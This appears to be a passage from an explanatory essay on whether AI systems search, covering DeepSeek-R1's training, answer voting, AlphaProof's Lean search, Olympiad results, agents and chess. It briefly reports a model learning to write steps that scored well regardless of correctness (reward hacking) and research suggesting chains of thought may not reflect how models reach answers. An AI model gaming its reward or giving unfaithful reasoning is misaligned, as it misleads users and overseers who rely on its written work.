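A recurrent network like the Sokoban player is a better subject for studying open-ended search, because it can take more steps on a harder problem. Researchers could give it levels of the same length with more and more dead ends, and let it compute for different numbers of steps before its first move. If it searches, it should need more steps as the number of dead ends grows, and its path channels should show it taking up and abandoning routes. If it has learned a fixed procedure for drawing one route, extra steps should stop helping once the route is complete.

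## Whether reasoning models search

A forward pass does a fixed amount of computation, but a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read everything written so far. A model can therefore compute for longer by writing more, much as the Sokoban network gained time by pacing. Developers can also run a model many times on the same problem and compare the results. Both methods need something to judge the candidates, as evaluation does in a chess program.

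| Arrangement | What the system tries out | What judges the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One long chain of thought | One approach after another | The model itself, as it writes |
| Many sampled answers | Complete answers, written separately | A vote, a learned scorer or a set of tests |
| Tree search | Single steps, branching from many points | A program that checks each step, and a value network |
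| A team of agents | Parts of the job, or rival attempts at it | Another agent, a person, or software such as a compiler |

A system that produces a thousand candidates gains nothing from them unless it can tell the good ones from the bad.

### Trying approaches in one chain of thought

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 and described what reinforcement learning had taught it. The model corrected its own mistakes, broke hard steps into easier ones, and tried a different approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did publish a method that produces similar behaviour, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

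1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the right one in mathematics or by running test cases in programming. It ignores the reasoning, except that the model has to mark where the reasoning begins and ends.
3. Each solution gets the score A = (r − mean) / std, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group of 16.
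4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and those in solutions with negative scores less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This may be why the method needs a capable model to start with. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they didn't improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

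This training involves no tree search. It resembles the stage in which DeepMind improved a copy of AlphaGo's policy network by making the winning side's moves more likely. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, was given no human examples of reasoning during this training, yet its score on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often as it went back over earlier steps.

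In one example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice, got a fourth-degree equation in x, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. Giving up on that approach makes sense, because fourth-degree equations are hard to solve directly. But the equation is quadratic in a, and solving for a gives two candidates, a = x² + x + 1 and a = x² − x.

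Substituting a number for a shows which candidate to keep. If a is 3, the first candidate gives x = 1, and √(3 − √4) equals 1. The second gives x ≈ 2.30, but the left-hand side is then about 0.83, so it fails. A solver who checks both this way has carried out a very small search, generating two continuations and using substitution to evaluate them.

In a chain of thought, the model has to do its own checking and can make mistakes. DeepSeek found that R1's chains still sometimes ended before reaching a thorough answer or kept following a wrong line of reasoning.

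### Choosing among many answers

The simplest way to use several answers is to take the most common one. OpenAI and *DeepSeek-R1* both tested this on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One answer | Most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Voting works best when a model's wrong answers are spread over many possibilities. If a model gets the right answer 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer almost always wins a vote among 64 samples, but a wrong answer that comes up 40% of the time would usually beat it. An AIME answer is a whole number up to 999, so there are many ways to be wrong. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is multiple choice, so each question has only a few wrong answers. Voting raised o1's score there only from 77.3%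 to 78.0%, and slightly lowered its score on the biology questions.

The same model can score higher when its answers are evaluated better. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each AIME problem with o1 and ranked them with a learned scoring function, the model's score rose to 93%.

OpenAI also entered a model based on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs for each problem and chose 50 using the public test cases, tests that the model had written, and a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, so that the competition's grader did the evaluating, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model evidently wrote programs good enough for a gold medal but couldn't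 reliably pick them out.

Extra computation also helps more in one long chain of thought than in many separate answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, 16 answers from GPT-4o used more tokens in total than one answer from R1, yet voting among them barely improved GPT-4o's score. The separate answers repeat the same mistakes, while a chain of thought can build on its earlier steps.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

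Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, called o1 the most general merger yet of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning (podcast page, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*). DeepSeek's experience suggests that AlphaGo's reinforcement learning carried over to language models much more easily than its tree search.

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero's method. It had the model split its answers into steps, searched over the steps with MCTS and a pre-trained value model, trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle. Text has far more possible continuations than Go, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each point, but the search then got stuck in local optima. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and DeepSeek couldn't train that model well enough for repeated cycles to keep improving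 the results.

Scoring each step of a chain of thought with a separate model, instead of scoring only the final answer, had similar problems. It is hard to tell where one step of an argument ends, and to judge whether a step is right before the argument is complete. The model being trained also learned to write steps that scored well whether or not they were correct, which researchers call reward hacking.

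Tree search still helped when DeepSeek used it only while answering, with a value model trained beforehand, and the company cautioned against concluding that the method can't work. Later researchers have used tree search in training again. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a tree of reasoning steps for each problem and chooses which step to extend next from all the unfinished lines of reasoning, instead of working down from the root each time.

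### AlphaProof's search in Lean

The obstacles DeepSeek met largely disappear when a program can check every step. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs as code, and its software accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's search to Lean.

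A position in AlphaProof's search is an unfinished proof, consisting of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, a short Lean command that changes this state, and Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work. The search uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how many more the proof needs.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that AlphaProof must prove separately, such as P and Q when the goal is to prove both. Each tactic subtracts one point, and a split goal has the value of its hardest part, the one that needs the most tactics. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the goal's value is −7 rather than the sum, −10. This is the minimax rule again, with the hardest part in place of the opponent's best reply.

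Mathematics has no single starting position like the empty board in Go self-play, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many were poor translations, but AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any of them and learn from the result. The training made search more efficient. The finished version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search.

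For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does not rely on search alone. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trains on them before trying the original again. The table shows how many problems it solved with different amounts of computing per problem, measured in time on one of Google's AI chips. The Olympiad column leaves out geometry. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.

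| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The run in the last row used 360,000 times as much computing as the run in the first, and solved less than twice as many Olympiad problems. A perfect checker guarantees that a finished proof is right, but it doesn't help the program decide where to look for one. AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, but about 20% of those in combinatorics.

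At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. But experts first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution.

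### From Lean to plain language

A year later, general language models did better in less time and without Lean. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded them. Hubert and colleagues' paper, published in November 2025, still described the Olympiad as out of reach for language models.

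OpenAI's model also solved five of the six problems. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power while the model answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, Brown confirmed this but shared no technical details.

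Gemini used neither AlphaProof's search tree nor its proof checker, but it still generated and compared alternatives. Luong and Lockhart attribute part of its success to "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them before answering. Gemini was also given a collection of well-written solutions to other problems and some general hints on Olympiad problems, so the result doesn't only reflect reasoning from scratch.

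No program can check a plain-language proof as Lean checks a formal one, so the models must have had some other way of telling good attempts from bad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that OpenAI's team applied reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify, and that the model responded that it couldn't solve the sixth problem. A model that couldn't judge its own work would probably have written a proof anyway.

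*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had closed the remaining gap by earning all 42 points.

### Dividing the work among agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program, and see the results. Several agents working on one job are searching if they try different approaches to it and something picks the best. If each does a different part of the job, they aren't searching, but something still needs to evaluate their work, because one wrong part can spoil the whole.

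If an agent gets each part of a 20-part job right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 36% of the time. If a checker catches every error and the agent gets one more try at each failed part, that rises to 95%. Adding the checker helps more than improving the agent would, unless the improved agent got each part right at least 99.75% of the time.

DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad entry worked on a similar principle, with two programs instead of a team. Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer and then prove it, but AlphaProof can only try to prove or disprove a statement it is given. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then spent two to three days on the remaining statements.

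Quanta Magazine reports that agents have transformed software engineering since autumn 2025. Kambhampati and Mitchell both told the magazine that the best systems succeed partly because ordinary software guides the models and checks their output. Programming suits this approach because a computer can compile and test the code after every change. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, uses Lean to do the same for mathematics.

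### A problem nobody had solved

In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a triangle with sides of one unit, for example, give three such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. A language model that only retrieves text resembling its training data should fail on a problem like this, which nobody had solved.

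Kambhampati doesn't dispute the result, and told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times." He still thinks reasoning models work by approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model has absorbed many examples of what steps in an argument look like, and can combine them into a plausible result that someone then checks.

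This claim is weaker than the one he tested with PlanBench, which predicted that models would fail on problems that looked unfamiliar. Because it allows models to stitch together new proofs, it no longer predicts failure on unsolved problems. It may still correctly describe how the models work, but new proofs wouldn't be evidence against it, since human mathematicians also build proofs out of steps they have seen before.

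OpenAI disclosed little about how its model found the proof. Bubeck, who moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, told the magazine that the model hadn't used Lean, because people don't use Lean when they reason. OpenAI released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, its coding agent, though Bubeck said the company had released the chain of thought itself. Such a summary can show which ideas led to the proof, but not how many others the model tried and dropped, so readers can't judge from it how much the model searched.

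OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chains of thought since o1. In 2024 it gave several reasons, including competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning it hadn't trained to look acceptable. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now have similar policies.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

Even a complete chain of thought might not show how a model reached its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) collect evidence for this in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They accept that models do better when they write intermediate text before answering, but deny that the text's meaning explains the improvement.

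Their clearest experiments use mazes. The researchers solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the route with the shortest estimated total length. They then trained small networks to write out the steps of the search followed by the path. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check whether the steps were valid and led to the path the network gave. Whether the steps passed this check was only loosely related to whether the path was correct, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

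The researchers then trained other networks on steps taken from the wrong mazes. These networks found correct paths about as often as those trained on the right steps. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed right and wrong steps, which suggests that the networks benefit from a consistent pattern, whatever it means. Steps from searching a different maze can't be a search of this one, so the networks must have found the path some other way.

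The length of the text was also a poor guide to how much search a problem needed. Networks trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long sequences of steps when they had to cross an open field with no walls, and sometimes ran out of space. A* solves this problem almost immediately, so the text should have been short if it were a search.

Quanta Magazine describes further evidence from language models. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had little effect on the answer, and that deleting half of them barely hurt performance.

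Some of these findings are consistent with search. Nearly all the positions Deep Blue examined had no effect on its move, because they belonged to lines it rejected. A model that tries four approaches and keeps one will also write many steps that its final answer doesn't depend on. To tell these steps apart from meaningless text, researchers would have to change the result of a check that led the model to abandon an approach, then see whether the model stuck with that approach. This would be the equivalent of activation patching for written reasoning.

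The maze experiments are harder to explain away, but their networks were small and learned only one task, which they may have been able to do within their forward passes. Bubeck dismissed critical papers from 2025 for a different reason, saying that Apple's results came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the intermediate text works like a prompt the model writes for itself. Some extra text makes the right answer to a task more likely, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce such text, whether or not a person could follow it. DeepSeek's results partly support this. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and performance fell slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. Newer models can also solve more problems without written reasoning, so less of the computation behind an answer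 now appears in the text.

### Chess without a board

Language models play chess badly, even though they were trained on a great deal of writing about it and its rules are exact. In July 2026 the best model on ChessBench, a website that tests language models at chess, was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a rating of 1,149, according to the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). On the usual scale, a player with that rating would score about 12% of the points against an ordinary club player rated 1,500. The same model had solved more planning problems than a leading planning program.

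The post reports that even Gemini forfeits up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and that weaker models forfeit up to about a third. It concludes that language models fail to keep track of the board. Claude wrote this summary of the benchmark, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives Claude Opus a legal-move rate of 8%, or 73% when the prompt lists the legal moves, but a model that broke the rules so often would forfeit nearly every game. The figures may come from different tests. They are less reliable for exact comparisons than for the general conclusion that the best models play like casual players and sometimes break the rules.

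Losing track of the board would also spoil any search a model tried to do in writing. By LeCun's formula, a model that updates the position correctly 95% of the time after each ply has the right position only 74% of the time after six plies. When it has the wrong position, its evaluation is worthless. AlphaZero's search avoided this problem because it used the exact rules.

A lack of search can't be the main reason language models play chess badly, because DeepMind's search-free network plays at grandmaster level. That network receives the whole board as input and learned from billions of scored moves, whereas general language models learn chess mostly from text, where a game is a list of moves, usually without any assessment of how good each move was.

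### Tasks without a checker

Reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check an answer. When OpenAI had people compare o1-preview with GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that depend on language. DeepSeek attributed the difference to the reward used in training. A second language model could reliably compare a short answer with the correct one, but it couldn't reliably judge essays and other long texts, where people disagree about what counts as right.

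Reasoning models would then do well on tasks with a reliable checker and badly on tasks without one. Chess doesn't fit, because a simple program can check every move and result, yet language models still play badly. A checker evidently helps only if it is used in training or is available while the model is working. The Olympiad proofs are an exception in the other direction, since the models wrote them in plain language and people had to grade them. So a model's success depends partly on how many attempts developers can check, and on how well its own judgement can replace a checker.

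Relying on that judgement is risky. Kambhampati and colleagues consider language models problematic as checkers of other models' answers, and recommend that a program or a capable person check the solution itself. Their recommendation doesn't cover the cases Graepel asked about, such as a medical decision, where nobody can check the answer in time.

In those cases the user has to judge the answer, often by reading the model's reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues tested how people do this with answers they can't verify themselves. Seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made people trust the answers more whether or not they were right, so they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answers.
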